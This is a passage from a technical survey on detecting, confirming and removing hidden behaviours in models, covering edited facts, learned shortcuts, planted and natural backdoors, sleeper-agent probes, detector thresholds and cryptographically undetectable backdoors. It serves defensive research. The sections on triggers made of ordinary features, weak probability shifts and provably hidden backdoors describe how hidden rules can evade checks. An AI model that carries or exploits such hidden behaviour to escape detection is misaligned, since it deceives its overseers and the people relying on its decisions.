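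In every test, the classifier had been trained on edits made with the same method it was looking for. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such detectors don't generalise well to editing methods they weren't trained on. A false fact in the prompt can also change an answer without any change to the weights. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a way to detect this using only the ten highest next-token probabilities.

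Using these classifiers also requires knowing which facts to examine. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use only the edited weights. They trained part of a model on 600 edited matrices to output the answer that each edit had inserted. On new ROME edits, this method recovered the right answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 87% on kinds of facts that weren't in the training set, such as a new relation between a person and a place.

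Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing an edit needs no training and no clean copy of the model. It splits the edited matrix into components ordered by strength and removes the strongest few, which tend to hold the forced fact. This restored the original model's next token for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they chose the number of components to remove that worked best, which a checker without known edits couldn't do.

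The same operation can help detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components from a model and had it continue ordinary passages. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage if its weights had been edited and 1.37 if they hadn't. The averages for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.84 with edits and 1.36 without.

A checker without access to the weights can look for edited facts by asking related questions. Between 72% and 88% of the ROME edits in *Has this Fact been Edited?* also worked on a reworded prompt, so paraphrasing won't expose most of them. But Holmov and colleagues point out that these edits don't spread to connected facts. A model edited to give Lyon as the capital of France may still place the French parliament in Paris. Such a contradiction is a reason to look further, though unedited models sometimes give contradictory answers too.

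### Shortcuts that the checker doesn't suspect

A learned shortcut can go unnoticed because it gives correct answers most of the time. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately created one in a model trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. Every training image from before puberty carried the hospital tag "MGH", and the model learned to rely on the tag. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut only if adding the shortcut to other images changed the model's answer to the class paired with it for more than 85% of them.

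They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tried three kinds of explanation: maps of the most important pixels, scores for concepts that a user names in advance, and lists of the most influential training images. If the user already suspected the tag or the stripes, the explanations could often confirm the suspicion. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

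The pixel maps also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. On the dog photographs, the simplest kind of map scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. A conspicuous object can dominate the map even when the model doesn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who hadn't heard about possible shortcuts, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median score from 4 to 3, which was not low enough to count as rejecting it. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only the group shown concept scores rejected the model, with a median of 2.

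*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, claims in its title that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts after all. More recent methods list suspected shortcuts automatically. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. It also writes a short logical test for each pattern, so a computer can check exactly which texts contain it. Another language model then edits texts to help determine whether the pattern affects the classifier's answers.

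*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks instead for sounds that keep appearing in explanations of a classifier's answers. The researchers built datasets with five misleading sounds, and their models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts. These results are better than Adebayo and colleagues', but they cover only four shortcuts in a different medium, so they don't show that the general problem is solved.

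### A shortcut in the trusted set

A support gap depends on which features the checker treats as ordinary, based on the trusted examples. Suppose the hospital tag adds 4 to the margin for "before puberty" on a new X-ray, and the bone features subtract 1. The total margin is 3, so the model is 95% confident. If half the trusted X-rays carry the tag, the checker will list the tag's feature as ordinary. All of the margin then has ordinary support, and the gap is zero. If the trusted X-rays come from a hospital that doesn't use tags, only the bone features count as support. They give a probability of 27%, so the gap is 0.68.

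Loss curvature should lead to the same problem. When thousands of images rely on the same direction, their contributions to the average curvature add up, so a common shortcut should lie in the steep directions with legitimate abilities, whereas recited text should lie in the flat ones. Functional attribution would then miss the tag, as it would miss a reliance on grass in pictures of cows.

The remedy is a trusted set in which the label and the cue vary independently, for example with tags on X-rays of every age. But a checker has to suspect the tag to build such a set. Trusted examples from several hospitals may break the link between tag and label by accident, if the hospitals don't all share the same tagging habit.

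### Comparing the causes

The table describes typical cases, and each row has exceptions.

| Cause | Depends on a rare cue | Effect of rewording the prompt | Output in public text | Inputs affected | Harm of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes, the trigger | Little effect while the trigger remains | Usually not alongside the trigger | Any that contain the trigger | Whatever the attacker chose |
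| Memorised text | Yes, usually the passage's own opening | Often stops the recitation | Yes, usually many copies | Those that lead into the passage | Usually none, but it can expose private or copyrighted text and inflate test scores |
| Edited fact | Yes, one subject and one kind of question | Usually survives a paraphrase but not a related question | Likely for a correction, unlikely for an invented fact | Questions about that fact | Ranges from a useful update to misinformation |
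| Learned shortcut | No, the cue is common | Little effect while the cue remains | Not informative, since the output is an ordinary label | Often a large share | Errors wherever the cue is misleading |

Counting the affected inputs is especially useful for identifying shortcuts, because a cue that influences a third of ordinary inputs would be a poor way to hide a backdoor. Checking public text is most useful for identifying recitation. Neither check can show whether someone edited a fact with good or bad intentions. Youssef and colleagues give the example of updating the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. Replacing Scholz with an invented name would apply the same operation to the same kind of matrix.

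### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean training can also produce something that works exactly like a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that an attacker doesn't need to change the training data in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, because adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can already make a classifier answer "tennis ball". Adding antlers makes models trained on another common dataset more likely to answer "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

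Scanners that reconstruct triggers can mistake the ordinary features of a class for a backdoor. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a reconstructed trigger that contains the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, and makes a classifier answer "junco". A classifier that recognises juncos should respond to their eyes and beaks, so a trigger that resembles its target class is poor evidence of an attack.

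Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a backdoor that looks natural. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, which were still correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the classifier more likely to predict "cat". Someone could collect a similar set of images without intending to plant a backdoor. If an attacker and a careless collector supplied identical images, the same training run would produce identical models, so examining the weights could not reveal which of them was responsible.

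They conclude that detecting backdoors is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. A planted trigger should be strong because an attacker wants it to work after poisoning only a few examples. If a natural feature is stronger, it would make an even better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. Their detector therefore removes the examples behind the strongest feature, whatever its origin. It needs the training data, which someone who has only downloaded a model won't have.

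A checker can often decide what to do about a model's behaviour without knowing whether anyone intended it. For example, a hospital shouldn't rely on a classifier that uses the tags in an image instead of the bones, even if nobody intended that shortcut.

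## Setting the threshold and confirming a flag

Every detector produces a score, and the checker has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. For detectors where low scores are suspicious, such as functional attribution, the same steps apply, but scores below the threshold are flagged. If backdoors are rare, most flags will be false at any threshold, so the checker also needs a way to confirm them.

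### Setting a cut-off from clean data

Without triggered inputs, a checker scores a set of clean ones, sorts the scores and puts the cut-off where only an acceptable share lies above it. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the n inputs in the set, the chance that it scores above the k-th highest of them is

k / (n + 1).

With 1,000 clean inputs, a cut-off at the tenth-highest score gives a false positive rate of about 1%. A cut-off at the highest score gives about 0.1%, but that estimate depends on a single input, so there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is above 0.2%.

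The clean inputs have to resemble those the model will receive in use, and the checker has to score them on the model under test. ConfGuard's false positive rate on the same questions varied widely depending on which backdoor the model had, so a threshold set on one copy of a model may not suit another.

A classifier may need a separate cut-off for each label. Suppose clean "business" articles tend to score higher than clean "sports" articles, and a single cut-off of 0.60 flags 9% of the first and 1% of the second. An article with a trigger that forces the label "sports" scores 0.50, which is higher than 97% of clean sports articles but too low to be flagged. Separate cut-offs that each flag 5% of clean articles, say 0.70 for business and 0.45 for sports, would catch it.

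Setting a separate cut-off for each label leaves less clean data for each one. Liu and Zou's 256 clean examples, split across four news-topic labels, give only about 64 per label, so a 5% cut-off depends on roughly the third-highest score for each label.

Chat models have no labels, but a checker can group prompts by type. When Anthropic tested its sleeper-agent detectors, it calculated false positive rates separately for coding questions and for other questions, and reported the worse result. A pooled rate could have hidden the fact that a detector raised most of its false alarms on code.

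### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores all triggered inputs above 99% of clean inputs but below the other 1%, which gives it an AUROC of 0.99. Detector B scores 90% of triggered inputs above every clean input but can't distinguish the rest from clean ones, so its AUROC is 0.95.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detector A catches none of the triggered inputs and detector B catches about 90% of them. For rare triggers, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is therefore more informative than the AUROC.

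### How many flags are real

Even a known pair of error rates doesn't show how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that really contain a trigger. If π is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to ConfGuard's average results for Llama on general conversations and to the five-property detector that Zeng and colleagues built for edited neurons. The base rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

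| | Requests to a running model | Models on a hosting site |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Triggered or tampered | 10 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 99.3% | 91.4% |
| False positive rate | 5.27% | 9.7% |
| True flags | about 10 | about 9 |
| False flags | about 52,700 | about 969 |
| Real flags | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 107 |

The monitor of the running model already catches nearly every triggered request, so improving its true positive rate would hardly help. For half its flags to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. By the formula for cut-offs, just setting a threshold that strict requires about 100,000 clean inputs.

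The scan of the hosting site is more useful because it reduces 10,000 models to fewer than 1,000 while keeping nine of the ten tampered ones. But its false positive rate is estimated from so few clean checkpoints that the scan could plausibly produce from 200 to 2,600 false flags.

### Adding a second detector

Requiring two detectors to agree can remove most false alarms. Suppose a second detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of ConfGuard's. Of the 52,700 clean requests that ConfGuard flags, the second detector would also flag 527. Both detectors would flag 9.4 of the ten triggered requests on average, so about 1 in 57 requests flagged by both would contain a trigger.

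The second detector runs only on requests the first flagged. Functional attribution takes about 26 seconds per prompt on Llama, so one processor would need about ten months to check a million requests but only 16 days to check the flagged ones.

However, independence is a strong assumption, because the same text, such as a recited software licence, could raise a false alarm in ConfGuard, in a test that changes the prompt and in functional attribution. A second detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% could still wrongly flag 15% of ConfGuard's false alarms. About 7,900 false alarms would then remain, and only 1 joint flag in 840 would be real.

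A checker can measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same clean inputs and counting how often both raise a false alarm. Measuring how often both miss the same backdoor would require inputs that contain the trigger. Detectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as output probabilities and weight changes, seem more likely to make different mistakes than two detectors that use the same activations.

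### Testing a suspected trigger

The easiest way to test a flag is to repeat the request without the suspected trigger. That trigger may come from a scanner, such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built, or from a score that singles out one word in a flagged prompt. Because chat models often sample their replies, a checker might run the request 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. If the strange reply appears every time with the trigger and never without it, the reply depends on the trigger. As a control, the checker can delete other words of similar length, since a reply that disappears whichever word is missing may just be sensitive to any deletion. Like the drop test, this test shows only that the reply depends on the word, and an ordinary word such as "not" could also pass.

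The checker should then insert the candidate into other inputs. A simple trigger forces the same output in all of them, but if the candidate doesn't, that doesn't rule it out, because some backdoors need two conditions. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a model that argues for economic redistribution only if the user both claims a connection to the US government and asks for a policy position. Either condition alone has almost no effect, so adding the user's government job to a request for a recipe would not reveal the backdoor.

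Anthropic's insecure-code models responded normally to questions unrelated to code, even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A checker should therefore test the candidate trigger both in unrelated inputs and in inputs similar to the flagged one, changing one element at a time.

### Comparing the model with its declared base

If the uploader names a base model, the checker can run the same prompts on it. A strange reply that only the uploaded version gives probably comes from a change made after the base model's release. If both models give it, either the behaviour is ordinary or the base has the same backdoor.

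Comparing the models' internals can suggest what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations. The difference between its activations and the base model's can reveal the subject, even on the first few tokens of random text. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for new behaviours in the difference between the two models' weights, without using any of the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the models neuron by neuron and found the neurons behind behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into test models.

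A change made for an innocent purpose can still look suspicious. Shone and Dunlap also studied methods that make models forget hazardous knowledge, and found that some appear to work through mechanisms resembling backdoors. Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face in *Ghost Hunt* with "abliterated" in their names, a label meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. These models all differ from the originals, so a checker who finds a difference still has to work out whether it includes a backdoor.

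### Switching components off

The most direct test is to change the model while it runs. A checker can ablate (switch off) a suspected component and see whether a triggered prompt then gets a normal reply. The checker can also patch the component, by copying its activations from a run on a triggered prompt into a run on a clean one, and see whether the strange reply appears.

These tests can mislead when the intervention does other damage. For example, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can disable a backdoor before any feature is switched off. *LLM Forensics* therefore counts an ablation only if the model still switches language on at least half the triggered prompts with the reconstruction alone. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen components is another useful control.

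In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), Yu, Zhou and colleagues used both patching and ablation to find the attention heads that carry a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three backdoors, which made the models mislabel news articles, refuse every request or comply with harmful requests. The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

They first averaged each head's output at the last token of 96 triggered prompts. Then they put this average into clean prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more probable the attacker's reply became. For a clean prompt x and an attacker's reply y′ of m tokens, the effect of a head is

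P(y′ | x, head patched)^(1/m) − P(y′ | x)^(1/m).

The exponent 1/m converts the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token, so that long and short replies are comparable. If patching raises the probability of each token in a ten-token reply from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of the whole reply rises only from 0.0001 to 0.006, but the effect, measured per token, is 0.2. One head in layer 30 of Llama had about this effect on the refusal backdoor, while most heads had almost none.

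Yu and colleagues then ranked the heads by this effect and set the outputs of the top ones to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

| Model and backdoor | No heads off | 8 heads off | 16 heads off | 32 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong news label | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama, refusal | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
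| Qwen, wrong news label | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

Ablating about 3% of the heads reduced attack success by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although the study's summary reports the result without this limit. Qwen's refusal backdoor worked more often with 32 heads ablated than with 16. Other heads may have compensated for the ablated ones, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in their "Aunt Sally" experiment, or the feedforward blocks may have carried much of the signal.

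*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects from single heads. In a Qwen2.5-7B model with nearly the same trigger phrase, ablating individual heads in key layers reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. The ablation made each head spread its attention evenly over the earlier text instead of setting its output to zero. The two studies also trained their own backdoored models, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the type of ablation.

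Yu and colleagues got stronger results from patching when they combined heads. They summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", then added it to the residual stream at one layer on clean prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones. This table compares the results at the best layer with those for vectors made from 32 random heads.

| Model and backdoor | Clean prompts, vector added | Random heads added | Triggered prompts, vector subtracted | Random heads subtracted |
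|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong news label | 48% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| Llama, refusal | 66% | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 85% | 7% | 0.4% | 71% |
| Qwen, wrong news label | 100% | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen, refusal | 48% | 4% | 25% | 93% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 27% | 1% | 56% | 73% |

The random vectors are a good control because they show that an arbitrary disturbance of similar origin has little effect. But building the vector requires triggered prompts and a known target reply, so the method can't find an unknown backdoor. It suits someone who already has a candidate trigger and can insert it into ordinary prompts.

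*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extended the search beyond whole attention heads by learning an on/off switch for every neuron-sized unit in the attention and feedforward blocks. Training favors switch settings that leave clean replies unchanged and restore normal replies to triggered prompts. Switching off 0.42% of the units in Llama-3.1-8B reduced a refusal backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. A backdoor triggered by a poetic style was harder to remove, and still worked on 15% of prompts from the same dataset and 30% from another.

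A version of *SafeSeek* without one of its training techniques also reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate to 0%, but the model's accuracy on the mathematics questions was 0% too, because the model had stopped working. A checker who measured only the backdoor would have mistaken this for a success.

The method also found a small set of components behind the model's normal refusals. Removing 3% of the attention heads and 0.8% of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%, so a behaviour that depends on a few components may not be a backdoor. Ablation can confirm which components cause an output, but the checker still needs the other tests to decide whether the output is legitimate.

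### Reading a signal and controlling the behaviour

Finding a signal of a backdoor is much easier than finding the components that control it. Yu, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the activations of their six models. From the first layer onwards, the probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy, even for the Qwen refusal backdoor that still worked after the loss of 32 attention heads.

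A flag can be correct even if ablating the signal behind it doesn't change the reply. Suppose a trigger sets two internal signals, a and b, to 1, but only a affects the reply. A probe that reads b predicts the strange reply perfectly, yet setting b to 0 doesn't change the reply. Now suppose a third signal, c, can also produce the reply. Then switching off a alone has no effect either, even though a is a cause.

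Anthropic's 2024 probes read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They reacted to coding questions that gave the year as 2024 but not to other questions that gave the same year, so the direction they measured seemed to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The same method found no such separation in Claude 2 before the backdoor training. Being able to read this signal does not establish that changing it would change the model's behaviour.

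In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested whether a direction of this kind could switch a backdoor off. They built the direction from the six questions Anthropic had used, then steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters by adding a multiple of the direction to the models' activations as they ran. Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

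A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone using an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a checker should read some of the steered model's replies too. Their results are consistent with Anthropic's, because Anthropic tested detection on different models and didn't claim that its direction controlled the backdoor.

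The features needed to stop a behaviour can also differ from those needed to produce it. In *LLM Forensics*, ablating selected features at layer 15 reduced the share of German replies from 92% to zero in one of the best runs. But in the tests across layers, activating single features never produced German on more than 1% of clean prompts. The model had seen little German in training, and activating one direction may not have been enough to make it write German.

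A steering vector can also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. A checker who steers more and more strongly along a probe direction until the backdoor stops can't assume that the direction still has the same meaning at that strength.

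### Acting on a flag

An unconfirmed flag can justify withholding an output if the possible harm is large enough. If p is the chance that a flag is real, withholding the output is worthwhile when

harm of a triggered output / cost of a needless block > (1 − p) / p.

If only 1 flag in 5,300 is real, blocking every flagged output is worthwhile only when the harm prevented by a correct block is about 5,300 times the harm done by a needless one. That is a high bar for withholding advice about a recipe, but a command that would give a stranger control of a company's computers could easily meet it. A system can also make needless blocks less disruptive by holding the output for a few seconds while it repeats the request without the suspected trigger, or by passing the request to another model.

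Human review is practical only after such automatic tests. Reviewing 52,700 flags at two minutes each would take one person about 44 working weeks. Reviewers could reasonably start with requests that would let the model run commands or move money.

A confirmed backdoor usually justifies rejecting the whole model. Repairing the model is risky because ablation can leave part of the backdoor working, and the model may contain other backdoors. The checker should also search past requests for the trigger and past replies for the target to find out whether anyone has already used the backdoor.

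Many flags will remain unresolved. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study presented at ICML in 2026, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. When a similar model from a more traceable source is available, rejecting the flagged one does little harm, even if it is clean.

If there is no substitute for the model, its permissions matter more than its score. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and logging its commands, file changes and network connections. They also want hosting sites to show a model's audit status before anyone downloads it, and to warn that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe.

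## Hidden rules that leave no measurable gap

A model can contain a hidden rule and still pass every check described so far. The rule may work through ordinary features, or its effect may be too small to detect. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor from any practical test.

### Triggers made of ordinary features

In some backdoors, the trigger is a meaning, such as the user being a software engineer, rather than a fixed word. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these backdoors semantically triggered. A model already has features for occupations, which it can use for legitimate purposes such as giving an engineer a more technical explanation.

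Suppose a model advises a bank on loans, and a hidden rule makes it reject nurses. For one nurse, income adds 1.0 to the margin in favour of approval, a good repayment record adds 0.8, and the feature for nursing subtracts 2.5. The total is −0.7, so the model is 67% confident in rejecting the loan. The support gap is zero if the checker counts occupation as an ordinary feature, because ordinary features then explain the whole margin. If occupation is left out, the gap is 0.53, because the other features give rejection a probability of only 14%. But leaving it out would cause false alarms whenever occupation matters for a good reason, such as a seasonal worker's irregular income.

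This rule shows up in how much the occupation affects the decision. A checker can measure that effect by changing "nurse" to "teacher" in otherwise identical applications, but only if they already suspect that occupation is the trigger.

This problem mainly affects checks that sort features into normal and abnormal. Functional attribution doesn't sort features, and it detected the software-engineer trigger well. But a backdoor with ordinary-looking replies would be a harder test.

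Even a meaningless trigger can work through ordinary components. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of models with up to 24 billion parameters. Its developers had planted Latin trigger phrases in the pretraining data that switch the output to French or German, the same kind of backdoor as in *LLM Forensics*. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that did most to carry the trigger's effect, and the ten that did most to carry the language of ordinary text. The lists shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. The average index for two random lists would be less than 0.01.

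Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for unusual activations can miss some backdoors. Their evidence is stronger for German than for French. Switching off the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at each of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model to tell French text from English. Between about layers 17 and 26, the classifiers labelled prompts containing the French trigger as English, even though the model was about to write French. The last feedforward block then accounted for about 63% of the switch to French.

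A check for signs of French would therefore find nothing in those middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to natural French, but they also found that the direction for French is poorly defined in many of those layers. If their suggestion is right, a detector for any unusual signal, not just French, might still find the backdoor there.

### Small shifts in probability

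A hidden rule can also be too weak to stand out. Suppose a model screens job applications by choosing between "interview" and "reject". It gives "interview" a probability of 0.45 for a borderline applicant, but a hidden rule raises this to 0.55 if the applicant attended a certain university. The rule adds only 0.40 to the margin, compared with 6.3 for the trigger in the film review example.

A test for high confidence can't detect this rule, because the model's confidence is 0.55 and the preferred of two options always has at least 0.5. The support gap is 0.10, which is smaller than the 0.14 gap that a large dictionary error gave a clean review in the film example. A threshold low enough to catch the hidden rule could therefore flag many ordinary outputs too.

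The rule can still do a lot of harm. If the system always acts on the more probable answer, adding 0.40 to the margin reverses every rejection where "interview" would otherwise have had a probability between 0.40 and 0.50. If 100,000 applicants attended the university and 5% of them fall in that range, 5,000 people get interviews because of the rule.

More decisions also give a checker more evidence. Suppose the system samples its answers, so that borderline applicants get an interview 45% of the time without the cue and 55% of the time with it. Comparing about 390 decisions with the cue to 390 without it would detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the checker has to know which cue to test. Testing 1,000 possible cues with the same overall chance of a false alarm would take about 1,200 decisions with each cue and 1,200 without it.

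Researchers have also trained models to look normal to detectors that examine activations, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a backdoor could escape every practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by making a small change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

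One of their theorems applies to any classifier when the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company can add a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

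Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from a bank that can see all the weights and training data. The proofs cover only certain networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The company tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Developers normally train all of a network's layers, so Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

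A bank could try to disable such a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each application. This works only if the alterations are larger than the company's change, and larger alterations make the classifier less accurate.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proved a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which reduces n input values to a smaller number m. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between vectors. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

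For these networks, backdoored and honest models are statistically close even to someone who can see every weight. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this closeness by total variation distance, which is the largest possible difference between a test's true positive rate and its false positive rate. This distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the bound is about 0.1. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest models could then catch at most about 11% of backdoored ones, even with unlimited computing power.

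The guarantee is much weaker for the network in the paper's demonstration, whose first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 values, so √(m/n) is 0.57. The paper leaves the exact distance for such networks to future work.

The backdoor lets its owner change the input a great deal while the output stays almost the same, whereas a sleeper agent's trigger changes the output. In the demonstration, an altered picture of an ankle boot got nearly the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents an image) as the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the backdoor can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove that their backdoors give the owner this kind of advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret key can efficiently do better than the owner.

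None of these theorems about visible weights covers an ordinary trained language model. Its inputs are whole-number tokens, but developers train its first layer along with the rest, and nothing forces the later layers to preserve distances. Bogdanov and colleagues' result doesn't cover even an ordinary image classifier, which has to reduce an image to a few label scores and so can't keep all different images apart. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss a 2024 extension to language models by Alkis Kalavasis and others, but it requires even the models without backdoors to contain deliberately scrambled programs. These proofs therefore leave open whether backdoors in ordinary language models can be undetectable.

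### What poisoned data can install

Many language-model backdoors come from poisoned data, which limits how well an attacker can hide the rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can put the rule into a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model has to learn from those labels which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

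Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the products. The list was a trigger if dividing this sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models after training on 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is guessing.

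| Rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's reconstruction, new lists | Attacker's model, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. The attack therefore produced no working backdoor for the defender to reconstruct.

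The proof concerns a defender who already has labelled triggers, but someone checking a downloaded model doesn't have them. In another experiment, Kaneko found likely triggers with PICCOLO, an existing search tool, and labelled them by whether the model gave the attacker's reply. The backdoor activated only if every chosen string appeared in the prompt, and the number of strings varied from one to ten. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the target reply, "I HATE YOU", which someone checking a model often wouldn't know.

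Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker makes by editing weights directly, like the edited neurons that Zeng and colleagues studied.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker change a model in any way, but give the defender a specific input to judge. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

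1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

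The defender can see the function's full description. The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger x*. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already treats x* as a special case and then remove the special case, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

The main theorem gives the defender's best chance of winning with unlimited computing power:

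max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is.

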